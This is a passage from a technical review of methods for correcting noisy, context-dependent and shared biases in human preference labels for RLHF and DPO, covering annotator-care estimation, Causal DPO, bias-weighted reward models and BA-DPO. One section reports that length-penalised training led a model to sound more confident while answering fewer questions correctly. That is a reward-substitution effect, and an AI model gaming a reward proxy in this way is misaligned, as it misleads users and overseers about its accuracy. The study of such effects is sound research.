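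The method's performance also depends on the type of data and the reward model. On MultiPref, where annotators choose from a few ordered options instead of a continuous scale, the gain was only 0.5%, although a formula that had been accurate on other datasets predicted 18%. In another test, Raj treated HelpSteer2's five scoring attributes as if they were five raters. PEBS reduced the error on coherence by 42% with a Phi-3 reward model but increased it by 171% with Llama-3-8B and 110% with Yi-1.5-34B. The Llama and Yi models gave almost the same coherence score to every response, which may be why calibration failed.

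### When nobody votes on the same pair

Chatbot users write their own prompts, so two users rarely judge the same responses. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose a way to measure how careful these users are without such overlap. ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. Cai and Li suggest generating the two responses with models of different quality, because a careful user should choose the stronger model's response more often than a user who clicks at random.

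Let μ be the average probability that a careful user prefers model A's response, and c the user's level of care, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). Then

P(user chooses model A) = ½ + c (μ − ½).

This is the earlier formula for random flips, with c = 1 − 2ε. If μ is 0.8 and a user chooses model A in 31 of 50 comparisons, or 62%, the estimate of c is 0.12 / 0.3 = 0.4, with a standard error of about 0.23. If μ were 0.6, the standard error would be about 0.7, and we could learn almost nothing about c from 50 comparisons.

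The method uses expectation-maximisation (EM) to improve these individual estimates. It calculates the likely values of c, the user's level of care, from each user's choices and the current estimate of how care is distributed among all users. It then re-estimates that distribution. A developer can then use DPO to train a model on the labels from the users who seem most careful.

The choices alone cannot determine both μ and c. A fully careful user (c = 1) with μ = 0.6 and a user with c = 0.2 and μ = 1 would both choose model A 60% of the time. Cai and Li therefore assume that μ is known and the same for everyone, and suggest that experts could estimate it by labelling a few dozen comparisons. Assuming that μ is the same for everyone is harder to defend, because someone who asks easy questions that both models answer well will have a μ near one half, and will look careless even if they read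 every word. Cai and Li suggest grouping users by topic or using a reward model to estimate μ for each user.

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each. A reward model's choice stood in for that of a fully careful user, and each simulated user either followed it or chose at random. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on all users' labels, on those of the 80% who seemed most careful, and on labels filtered by the users' true level of care. The table shows the win rate against the model before DPO.

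| Models that wrote the responses | μ | All users | Estimated care | True care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B twice | 0.50 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the models differed in quality, but not when the same model wrote both responses, because careful and careless users then choose alike. The simulated users made exactly the random errors that the method assumes, and the same reward model supplied the correct labels and was used to calculate the win rates. Real users might also favour model A for a reason unrelated to quality, such as longer answers, and the method would then rate them as careful.

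### The assumption of one true label

Agreement can measure reliability only if every pair has one true label that is the same for everyone. Huang and colleagues state this assumption and add that the true preference is a statistical summary, not meant to impose a single correct answer. But their calculation still counts every vote that differs from the true label as an annotator error.

Ghafouri and colleagues identify the same assumption in RLHF generally, that combining conflicting votes recovers a true signal. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) questions what the combined label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. If annotators disagree because they value different things, the Dawid–Skene model will still produce a label and reliability scores, and it may give a low score to a consistent annotator with unusual tastes. Asking the same person a question more than once would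 help distinguish such an annotator from a careless one.

*Relatively Rational* replaces the true label with a reward for each response, and estimates these rewards together with how closely each annotator's choices follow them. This does not remove the problem, because the method can compare annotators only if they all share the same rewards. Cai and Li's method doesn't use agreement between users, but it similarly assumes that every careful user prefers model A equally often.

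## Adjusting for the context in which a label was given

Two careful annotators can give opposite labels to the same pair because they are answering different questions. The Dawid–Skene model would count one of them as wrong. The studies of annotators suggest that wording and framing can also shift labels. Causal DPO is designed to remove the effect of context by averaging over the contexts in which someone could have judged the pair. Another method uses a language model to look for signs of cognitive bias in the response that the annotator chose, and gives suspect labels less weight.

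### Two tasks in one dataset

HH-RLHF combines a helpfulness task with a harmlessness task. In the harmlessness task, Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers pick the worse response, so training treats the other one as preferred. The task influenced both the prompts people wrote and the standard by which they judged the responses. This makes the task a confounder, a variable that affects both what people are exposed to and how they react.

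Suppose a prompt asks how to open a locked car. Response A gives instructions and response B refuses. Suppose also that 80% of annotators judging helpfulness would prefer A, compared with 10% of those judging harmlessness. An equal mix of the two groups would give A 45% of the labels. But if nine in ten such prompts come from the harmlessness task, A receives only 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 10% = 17%. That figure depends on who tends to write such prompts as well as on what people think of the responses.

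*Distributional Preference Learning* compares reward models trained on the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, the harmlessness labels, and both together. It tests them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model ranked the harmful answer above the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks, the harmlessness model for 4%, and the combined model for 25%. The harmlessness model, however, was no better than chance at ranking pairs by helpfulness.

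### The backdoor formula

The standard remedy for a recorded confounder is to estimate the preference separately in each context u, then average the results using weights that don't depend on the prompt:

P(A preferred | do(x, y₁, y₂)) = Σ_u P(A preferred | x, y₁, y₂, u) × P(u).

The "do" means that someone sets the prompt and responses from outside, so they don't depend on the context. An estimate from ordinary data weights each context by P(u | x, y₁, y₂), the share of such pairs that come from that context, instead of by P(u). In the example, this change in weights accounts for the difference between 45% and 17%.

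The formula is valid if the context u meets the backdoor criterion, which *Proximal Identification and Estimation in Front-Door Causal Structures with Unobserved Confounding* (2026) attributes to Judea Pearl. The criterion requires that u is not a consequence of the prompt or responses, and that it blocks every path linking them to the label through a common cause. In HH-RLHF, the task creates one such path because it affects both the prompt and the label.

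Someone still has to choose P(u). Equal weights give A 45% in the example. Weighting the tasks by their number of comparisons in HH-RLHF, which has 2.7 times as many for helpfulness as for harmlessness, would give A 61%. Whether the adjusted preference favours A therefore depends on how much each task should count, which can't be determined from the labels.

### Causal DPO and its results

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, apply this idea to DPO. For each batch of preference pairs, the algorithm:

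1. Samples K contexts from a list.
2. Inserts each context into every prompt.
3. Computes the margin m_k for each version, with the context in the prompt for both the trained model and the reference policy.
4. Averages the K losses, so that the loss for one pair is −(1/K) Σ_k log σ(m_k).

Training takes about K times as long as plain DPO. On HH-RLHF, the contexts are the two tasks, and K is 2. The other dataset, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities, on subjects from baking to law. Its contexts are the communities, and the algorithm samples four at a time. SHP infers its labels from votes. According to Stanford's description of the dataset, a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, since the earlier one has had more time to collect votes.

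Le and colleagues compared Causal DPO with plain DPO and with β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch and filters outliers. They measured accuracy on held-out pairs and a win rate, for which a larger Qwen model compared each trained model's response with the one labelled as chosen in the dataset.

| Dataset and model | Accuracy: DPO | Accuracy: Causal DPO | Win rate: DPO | Win rate: β-DPO | Win rate: Causal DPO |
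|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Qwen 0.5B | 57.4% | 58.2% | 56.5% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, TinyLlama 1.1B | 58.2% | 60.2% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 56.8% |
| HH-RLHF, Qwen 3B | 60.2% | 62.9% | 58.2% | 59.9% | 57.5% |
| SHP, Qwen 0.5B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 52.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |
| SHP, TinyLlama 1.1B | 60.5% | 63.7% | 52.8% | 53.2% | 55.0% |
| SHP, Qwen 3B | 58.6% | 64.5% | 55.0% | 53.7% | 55.5% |

Causal DPO had the highest accuracy in all six comparisons and the highest win rate in five. But every accuracy in the paper is a multiple of 1/256, so the test sets probably contained only 256 pairs. If so, the gains over DPO on HH-RLHF amount to two, five and seven pairs, which could easily be due to chance. The gains on SHP, of 8 to 15 pairs, are less likely to be.

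The win-rate gain depends heavily on the judge. For Qwen 3B on SHP, Causal DPO led plain DPO by 0.5 points with the Qwen judge and by 14 points with a Mistral judge.

The judges also had instructions to choose the more helpful response, even for prompts from the harmlessness task, so they applied only one of HH-RLHF's two standards. In one published example, a user planning phishing scams asks whether a password-cracking tool is easy to use. The judge preferred the Causal DPO model's encouraging reply to the dataset's more hesitant one. These win rates therefore can't show whether the method balances helpfulness and harmlessness better than DPO does.

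### From the formula to the algorithm

The backdoor formula needs the preference in each context, but Causal DPO reuses a label given in one context under all the sampled contexts. Its training pairs contain only a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, so the algorithm never uses the context in which the annotator judged the pair.

This changes what it estimates. Suppose a share q of the labels on similar pairs favours response A. Each inserted context is paired with the same labels, so each of the K losses is lowest when σ(m_k) = q. The average of these K probabilities is therefore also q, the value plain DPO learns. The table shows the result for the locked-car example with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it.

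| Training | Support for A with "helpfulness" in the prompt | Support for A with "harmlessness" in the prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | not applicable | not applicable | 17% |
| Causal DPO | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| Each label under its own context | 80% | 10% | 45% |

The problem arises when Le and colleagues derive the loss. They write down the probability that an annotator would prefer A after the adjustment, then choose the model that makes the observed labels most likely under that probability. But the observed labels come from the unadjusted process, so fitting the model to them moves the "adjusted" probability to the unadjusted 17%.

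A later step replaces the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms, which gives an upper bound on the intended loss. The bound equals the intended loss only when the preference is the same in every context, and then no adjustment is needed. If the preference is 80% in one context and 10% in another, and the two are weighted equally, the intended loss is 0.80 and the bound is 1.26.

Causal DPO's gains therefore probably have another explanation. Training on several versions of each prompt may discourage the model from relying on incidental wording. The algorithm's accuracy measure also averages each reward over the sampled contexts, which could make the rankings more stable. Inserting meaningless words instead of real contexts would test both explanations. The only ablation compares sampling two, four and six communities, and accuracy shows no consistent trend.

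A version that follows the formula would train on each label under its own context and then average the model's predictions. This is possible because HH-RLHF separates its two tasks and SHP records the community of every post.

### Prompts that occur in only one context

Even this version needs labels on similar prompts from every context, a condition known as overlap. HH-RLHF provides little overlap because crowdworkers judged the prompts from each task only by that task's standard. In SHP, each post belongs to one community, so there is no record of how members of a cooking community would have voted on a question about cars. Stanford warns that a model trained on one community's preferences will poorly predict the preferences of an unrelated community.

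Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much this matters using a version of HH-RLHF with added synthetic labels, which score the helpfulness prompts for harmlessness and the harmlessness prompts for helpfulness. They trained reward models that were given the objective behind each label, and varied how often it matched the prompt's original task. The simple model received the objective as an extra input. The adversarial model had a separate output for each objective and a training penalty that discouraged its internal representation from revealing which objective was in use. The table shows accuracy on mismatched pairs, such as a harmlessness prompt judged for helpfulness.

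| Training labels whose objective matched the prompt | Simple model | Adversarial model |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (as in HH-RLHF) | 54.9% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 63.7% |

Without overlap, both models did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs, although the adversarial model ranked 68% of matched pairs correctly. When one label in ten was mismatched, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched pairs rose by 5.4 points and its accuracy on matched pairs did not fall. A developer could collect such labels by asking some annotators to judge the other task's prompts.

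### Confounders that nobody recorded

Le and colleagues also assume that the recorded context includes every confounder. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give an example where this assumption would fail. Medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and are more likely to prefer answers full of technical detail. Expertise then affects both the prompt and the label, but neither the task recorded in HH-RLHF nor the community recorded in SHP fully captures it.

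One way to handle unrecorded context is to infer it from the data. *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), which applies a similar adjustment to recommending items, sorts the data into soft clusters and treats them as contexts. The adjustment works only if the clusters match the real confounder.

*Distributional Preference Learning* tries to detect hidden context instead of removing it. Its reward models output a range of possible scores for each response, and the range should be wide where people judge by different standards. On HH-RLHF, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined without task labels. Ranking responses by a low point in the range penalises those that might be harmful. In the better of two versions, this cut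 from 25% to 13% the share of jailbreaks in which the harmful answer ranked higher. Accuracy on helpfulness fell by 2 points.

### Weighting labels by signs of cognitive bias

Some distortions can be seen in the choice itself. In a well-known experiment, people read that Linda is outspoken and concerned about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the more specific description, although it can't be more likely than the general one.

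Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give less weight to labels that seem to reflect such errors. They train a reward model, not a DPO model, and assume that

P(chosen response preferred) = σ(w × (r_chosen − r_rejected)).

The weight w is a "rationality" parameter. At w = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, and at w = 0 the annotator chooses at random. Horter and colleagues call it β, but it is not DPO's β. A language model estimates the probability D that the chosen response reflects a cognitive bias, and a logistic function converts this into the weight:

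w = σ(k(θ − D)).

The threshold θ is the value of D at which the weight is one half, and k sets how sharply the weight changes around θ. In the larger of the two experiments, θ was 0.40 and k was 30. With these settings, if the judge gives D = 0.50 when an annotator chooses the more specific description of Linda and D = 0.30 when one chooses the general description, the weights are σ(−3) ≈ 0.05 and σ(3) ≈ 0.95, respectively.

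With three biased labels for every correct one, an ordinary reward model would learn a gap of 1.1 in favour of the wrong answer. These weights would change that to a gap of about 2.6 in favour of the right answer, so a modest difference in the judge's estimate is enough to outweigh the biased majority.

### Results on simulated bias

Horter and colleagues tested the method on two sets of questions designed to trigger cognitive biases. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29 biases. They reduced each question to a choice between a correct or least biased answer and a biased one. They simulated the preference labels rather than collecting them from human annotators, by default with three labels for the biased answer and one for the correct answer. They trained a reward model on these labels and then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Mistral-7B.

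The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave the correct answer on CogBias. Before fine-tuning, it did so 42.4% of the time.

| Biased to correct labels | Fixed weight of 1 | Weight based on the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3:1 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5:1 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Guessing between two answers would give 50%, so the weighted model was only slightly better than chance at 5:1. It still did far better than the fixed-weight model, which learned to give the biased answer almost every time. On BRU at 3:1, the weighted model scored 49%, compared with about 10% for fixed weights. Its 8-point gain over the original model was not statistically significant, because the test set had only 21 questions.

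The method's success depends on how well the judge detects bias. On BRU, GPT-5.2 Thinking rated the biased answer as more biased in 98% of pairs. On CogBias, the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct reached 82% after a calibration step that used 20 annotated examples per bias. If the judge's scores for a bias were in the wrong direction on those examples, the researchers reversed them. Calibration for all 29 biases required 580 annotated examples, and choosing k and θ also used validation data. Compared with fixed weights, results improved by over 80 points on each of the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point on the four that it detected with less than 55% accuracy.

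The judge has to assess the chosen response as well as the situation. On BRU, weights based only on how likely a question was to trigger bias gave 9% accuracy, about the same as no correction. Such a weight reduces the influence of all the labels on a question equally, so the biased ones still outnumber the correct ones by three to one. But once the weight depends on which answer the annotator chose, the judge is largely deciding which answer is right. Horter and colleagues compared the method with fixed and random weights, but not with training directly on the judge's own choices, so it is unclear how much the human labels contribute.

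Applying the method to DPO would mean multiplying each margin by w, which gives each pair its own β in the loss. Horter and colleagues did not test this. Real annotators are also unlikely to make errors in such a regular pattern, and ordinary preference data rarely pair a biased answer with a demonstrably correct one.

### Distortion or part of the preference

Both methods are designed to remove the influence of context. This is easiest to defend for the Linda problem, because the error is provable and most people would presumably change their answer once they understood it. Horter and colleagues also describe a greater sensitivity to losses than to gains as a bias, but someone might stand by it after careful thought. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism when a language model overrules what people say they prefer.

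The task's effect on labels in HH-RLHF is less clearly a distortion. Requests to break into cars come mostly from the harmlessness task, so a model trained on the combined labels learns to apply that task's stricter standard to them. Bai and colleagues found that preference models trained on both kinds of data could learn to favour help when appropriate and polite refusals when not. A correct backdoor adjustment that weights the two tasks equally would raise support for the break-in instructions from 17% to 45%, which is probably not what the developer wants.

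If context is part of the preference, the model should learn to use it. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) recommends stating the context first and then modelling the preference within it. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this with Reddit communities. Like Causal DPO, it puts a community's name in the prompt during DPO, but it uses the name of the community that gave the label. The resulting answers were rated better than those of a model trained without the names, in both human and automated evaluations, while random names made the results worse. If Causal DPO samples SHP's 18 communities equally often, it attaches the wrong name 94% of the time.

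The benefit of knowing the community varies by subject. In a separate test with reward models, adding the community's name raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on gender and sexuality, but by only 0.1 points on science, where Kumar and colleagues expected communities to disagree less about values.

A deployed model often won't know the user's context, so it has to act on some average over contexts. *Distributional Preference Learning* gives the example of a college admissions assistant that could mention a grant for low-income students. Suppose the 80% of users with high incomes slightly prefer an answer that omits the grant, by a reward gap of 1, while the other 20% strongly prefer an answer that includes it, by a gap of 6. Averaging the probabilities, as the backdoor formula does, gives 59% support for omitting the grant. Averaging the rewards favours including it, by 0.4. *Distributional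 Preference Learning* proves that when the context is hidden, comparisons alone are not enough, in general, to determine which response has the higher average reward. A developer who wants to protect users with a strong need therefore has to record the context or ask people how much the difference matters to them.

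## Removing a bias that annotators share towards a response feature

Some biases hardly vary between contexts or annotators. If most people choose the longer of two equally good answers, neither comparing annotators nor averaging over contexts will expose the bias. Bias-Adjusted DPO (BA-DPO), the method of Ferrara and colleagues, requires the developer to name the suspect feature in advance, and then estimates how strongly annotators favour it. Someone still has to decide how much of that shared preference is bias, because this can't be determined from the labels.

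### Why agreement hides a shared bias

Suppose two responses are equally good, but every annotator perceives the longer one as better by a reward of 1. Each annotator then chooses the longer one with probability σ(1), or 73%. Two annotators agree on 61% of such pairs, compared with 50% if they were guessing. The agreement formula used to estimate reliability would therefore give each of them an estimated accuracy of 73%. An annotator who ignored length would agree with the others only half the time and get the same estimate as someone who guesses.

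Annotators do tend to choose longer responses and responses with lists. When one response in a MultiPref pair had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, annotators with a preference chose the longer one 73% of the time. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a dataset used to train several popular reward models. When only one response used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Neither figure measures bias alone, because longer and better-organised answers may also be more useful.

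### Earlier corrections for length

Length was the first such feature to get a correction for DPO. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that chosen responses in HH-RLHF were only about 5% longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7), but a model trained on this data with plain DPO wrote answers about twice as long.

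Their correction, R-DPO, subtracts a penalty of α per token from the reward that RLHF would maximise. Repeating the DPO derivation with this penalty gives the loss

R-DPO loss = −log σ(m + α(|y_w| − |y_l|)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. With α = 0.01, a chosen response that is 100 tokens longer adds 1 inside the logistic function. At the start of training, this cuts the pair's weight from 0.50 to 0.27.

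Later methods changed how DPO computes the margin. SamPO samples the token-level terms of the longer response so that both responses contribute the same number. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) separates verbosity from the rest of the likelihood and reports outputs 10–40% shorter. R-DPO and these two methods are specific to length, so a developer can't use them to correct for another feature. R-DPO also requires a choice of α.

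### A bias parameter inside the loss

BA-DPO replaces the fixed penalty with a parameter that it learns, for any feature that a program can detect in a response. Let δ(y) be 1 if response y has the feature and 0 otherwise, and let b_k be annotator k's bias towards it. The annotator judges by a perceived reward, r(x, y) + b_k δ(y), so the loss for one label is

BA-DPO loss = −log σ(m + b_k d), with d = δ(y_w) − δ(y_l).

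The term d is 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one does, and 0 if both or neither do. The method adds the bias to the reward, so β log Z(x) cancels as in ordinary DPO, and no reward model is needed. The bias parameters are separate from the language model and are not used to generate text.

The weight on a pair changes from σ(−m) to σ(−m − b_k d). The table shows the result for an annotator with a bias of 1.

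| Which response has the feature | m = −2 | m = 0 | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen one | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Both or neither | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Only the rejected one | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The model learns less from a label that follows the bias, because the bias already explains part of the choice, and more from a label that goes against it.

With the right bias parameter, BA-DPO weights the labels so that a shared bias towards length cancels out. Of 100 labels on pairs of equally good responses, about 73 favour the longer response and 27 the shorter one. At m = 0, plain DPO gives every label a weight of 0.50, which leaves a net pull of 23 towards length. BA-DPO gives the 73 labels a weight of 0.27 each and the 27 labels a weight of 0.73 each, so the two groups pull equally in opposite directions.

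Training adjusts b_k together with the language model. It rises when annotator k chooses responses with the feature more often than the current margins and bias predict. If a dataset has no annotator identifiers, all annotators can share one parameter.

### What the votes cannot determine

Add a constant c to the reward of every response that has the feature, and subtract c from every annotator's bias. The perceived reward of such a response is then

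(r + c) + (b_k − c) = r + b_k,

exactly as before. Every label keeps the same probability, so no quantity of labels can favour one value of c over another.

Suppose two annotators judge pairs of responses that differ only in whether they have the feature. The first chooses the response with the feature 73% of the time, and the second 50%. If the feature adds nothing to quality, their biases are 1 and 0. If it is worth a reward of 1, the first annotator is unbiased and the second has a bias of −1. In both cases, their biases differ by 1.

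Ferrara and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity BA-DPO adds to those of DPO. The loss is jointly convex in the rewards and biases, and each label has the same probability at every minimum. The votes therefore determine each difference b_k − b_j, but not the average bias. The result requires that a chain of shared comparisons connects all the annotators, and that only one of the two responses in each of these comparisons has the feature.

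Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) met the same obstacle in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, where they fitted a similar model to the choices of language-model judges. Across 48 sets of comparisons, changing the bias coefficient did not affect how well the model could fit the data, even with 26 times as many comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves more broadly that, whatever the true rewards are, some set of default choices would produce the same comparisons, and that a larger reward model doesn't help.

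Comparing annotators helps remove bias only if their biases differ. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) uses these differences to separate spurious features from quality, but its guarantee assumes that no spurious feature influences every annotator.

### Choosing what counts as bias

The choice of c does not affect the fit, but it greatly affects the optimal policy. Moving c from the biases into the reward multiplies the policy's odds of giving a response with the feature, rather than the same response without it, by e^(c/β). With c = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is e^10, or about 22,000.

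One way to choose c is to keep the feature as common in the trained policy's output as it is in the reference policy's. BA-DPO does this by default, though the loss does not guarantee it. Training starts with every margin and bias at zero, and either the language model or the bias parameters could fit the shared preference. The bias parameters, which have a much higher learning rate, fit most of it.

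The balance depends on that difference in speed. In a calibration test on names, described below, quadrupling the language model's learning rate cut the share of bias removed from 93% to 72% for one feature and from 84% to 55% for the other. The default also preserves any bias already in the reference policy.

The other way is to state a target rate t. If the current rate is p, the required shift is

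c = β × ( log(t / (1 − t)) − log(p / (1 − p)) ).

If a model signs 96.7% of its answers with a woman's name and the target is 50%, then c = 0.1 × (0 − 3.38) = −0.34.

An even split is a natural target for names, but length has no obvious equivalent. In the legal answers of *JudgmentBench* (2026), quality correlates strongly with length, perhaps because a good legal answer has to cover edge cases. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that, for stories, statistically removing the effect of length also removes any real quality correlated with length. Naming a feature and treating a shared preference for it as bias are therefore both value judgements. Ferrara and colleagues recommend involving the people these judgements affect.

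Xu and colleagues show that wrongly treating a preference for length as a bias can make results worse. They used a length correction to pick the best machine-written summaries in SummEval, a dataset in which human raters gave longer summaries higher scores. The correction reduced the share of the best summaries found from 52% to 43%.

One of the two sources of further evidence they propose is a small set of trusted labels. A developer can collect these and apply the correction only if the corrected model agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected model does. In their experiments, no harmful correction passed this test when there were ten or more trusted labels, but only 59% of helpful corrections passed, even with 40 labels.

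The second source is a pair of versions of the same content, one terse and one wordy. If both versions are equally good, the judge's choices between them measure the bias directly. Assuming equal quality is reasonable when the extra words are padding, as in their experiment. But the assumption treats elaboration as worthless, and the value of elaboration is what could not be determined from the labels.

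### Why a shared mean learns faster

Removing a shared bias depends on learning the average of the b_k, which is slow when each annotator has a separate parameter. Each label updates only one annotator's parameter, so with 227 annotators it moves the average by 1/227 of that update. BA-DPO can instead model b_k as a shared mean plus a personal deviation, so that every label on a pair that differs in the feature updates the mean directly.

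Under ordinary gradient descent with equally active annotators, the shared mean is learned exactly 227 times as fast. Ferrara and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which rescales each parameter's steps, and estimate that with it the shared mean is learned about 3.5 times as fast.

In one set of MultiPref runs, fitting a separate parameter for each annotator removed 17% of the increase in response length caused by DPO. A shared mean with a deviation for each annotator removed 54%, and a single pooled parameter removed 51%. Separate parameters still removed 16% when the labels were assigned to annotators at random, so the annotators' identities had contributed little or nothing to the 17%.

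### Planted name biases

To test BA-DPO against a known bias, Ferrara and colleagues signed UltraFeedback responses with first names from published studies of discrimination. Each name suggested that the signer was a woman or a man, and black or white. The sixty simulated annotators favoured women's names by about 1 on average and black-coded names by about the same amount, although a third leaned slightly against black-coded names. The table shows the probability that each model gave to names with the favoured feature.

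| Model and feature | Reference | DPO | BA-DPO, one pooled parameter | Shift removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, woman's name | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 89% |
| Qwen 0.5B, black-coded name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Llama 8B, woman's name | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 95% |
| Llama 8B, black-coded name | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 93% |

Estimating the bias as a shared mean plus a deviation for each annotator gave nearly the same models, removing 83–95% of the shift. This fits the theory, because a language model isn't given the annotator's identity and so can only learn the shared part of the bias. The deviations are instead useful for auditing annotators. The estimated biases correlated with the planted ones at 0.95 for women's names and 0.98 for black-coded names.

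Methods designed for disagreement did much worse. Group-DRO, which gives more weight to the groups that the model fits worst, removed only 4–18% of the shift. It can't correct a preference that all its groups share.

The test favours BA-DPO because the simulated annotators followed exactly the formula the method assumes. A fifth of the pairs also contained the same response under two different names, which isolates the bias in a way ordinary data rarely do.

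The correction also looks more complete in the probabilities than in the answers a user would see. When the 0.5B models generated answers, 100% of the signatures from plain DPO had a woman's name, compared with 74% under pooled BA-DPO and 61% under the reference policy. For black-coded names, the figures were 100%, 91% and 79%. BA-DPO therefore removed about 67% of the shift towards women's names and 43% of the shift towards black-coded names. Ferrara and colleagues prefer the probabilities because many black-coded names begin with the same few tokens, which ordinary sampling favours even in a balanced model.

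They also tested a target rate by using it to repair the 0.5B model that plain DPO had biased. They trained the model on pairs of its own answers that differed only in the name, with a fixed offset in the loss and no annotator labels. The calculated offset reduced the probability of a woman's name from 0.96 to 0.74. After they calibrated the offset to allow for the limited training time, the probability averaged 0.50 over three runs.

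### Longer answers and real annotators

The MultiPref test uses 227 real annotators, whose true biases nobody knows. Ferrara and colleagues counted a response as long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, which made 59% of the judgements relevant to the bias. The table shows the average length of the trained models' answers. The "gap" is the percentage-point difference between a model's accuracy in predicting annotators' choices when the responses differ in length and its accuracy when they don't, with a positive gap meaning it is more accurate when they differ.

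| Training | Qwen 0.5B: tokens | Qwen 0.5B: gap | Llama 8B: tokens | Llama 8B: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 289 | – | 310 | – |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO, pooled | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| BA-DPO, shared mean | 335 | 0.1 | 347 | 4.6 |
| R-DPO, α = 0.005 | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |
| SamPO | 421 | 8.8 | 383 | 6.1 |

BA-DPO removed 45–51% of the extra length, and around half with Mistral-7B. Removing all of it isn't necessarily better, since some of it may be useful. R-DPO removed 77–89%, but its negative gap suggests that it had begun to favour short answers.

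Ferrara and colleagues therefore use the gap to judge whether the correction went far enough. A gap near zero means that length no longer helps the model predict the labels. But if longer answers really are better on average, the right gap could be above zero, so this measure still doesn't distinguish annotator bias from a real difference in quality.

In earlier runs with the 0.5B model, plain DPO matched the annotators' choice on 52% of pairs whose responses had similar lengths and 64% of pairs whose responses had different lengths. With pooled BA-DPO, the figures were 52% and 53%. Length seems to account for almost everything this small model had learned about the annotators' choices, and the correction left its accuracy little better than chance.

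The strength of a preference in the labels doesn't predict how much DPO will amplify it. Annotators favoured responses with Markdown formatting about as strongly as they favoured long ones, but DPO raised the share of formatted answers from the 0.5B model by only 3.5 percentage points, less than the uncertainty between runs. DPO did open a gap of 6.6 points on pairs that differed in formatting, and BA-DPO reduced this gap to 0.4 or less.

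### Declaring one biased feature but not the other

BA-DPO corrects only the features that a developer declares. In one run on the signature data, Ferrara and colleagues declared the bias towards women's names but not the one towards black-coded names. The probability of a black-coded name stayed at 0.99. The probability of a woman's name fell only to 0.84, so the correction removed 28% of the declared shift, compared with 89% when they declared both biases. The model had concentrated its signatures on black women's names, so the undeclared bias towards black-coded names also kept the probability of a woman's name high.

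Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. When Ferrara and colleagues raised R-DPO's α to 0.02, answers shrank to 138 tokens, but the share with Markdown formatting rose to 70%, compared with 62% under plain DPO. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, saw a similar effect when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and a length penalty. The answers became shorter, but the model expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty.

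Standard tests can miss this substitution because they score a fixed set of responses, while training moves the model towards responses outside that set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set can reliably distinguish removing a bias from replacing it with another, even if the true rewards are known. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend measuring several features, including length, confidence and flattery, in the trained model's own answers. The BA-DPO experiments measured names, length and formatting in this way, but not confidence or flattery.

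## What correction does to near ties

The corrections described so far assume that each pair has a correct label, which an error or a bias may have hidden, but a near tie barely has one. At a reward gap of 0.2, a careful annotator prefers the better response 55% of the time and could easily choose differently another day, so it means little to call either label flipped.

Random errors hardly matter on near ties. Flipping 20% of the labels only changes a 55% preference to 53%. DPO causes a bigger problem by treating the annotator's choice as a full-strength label. At the start of training, a near tie has the same weight of 0.5 as every other pair. If no similar pair has the opposite label, training keeps increasing the model's preference for the response the annotator happened to pick.

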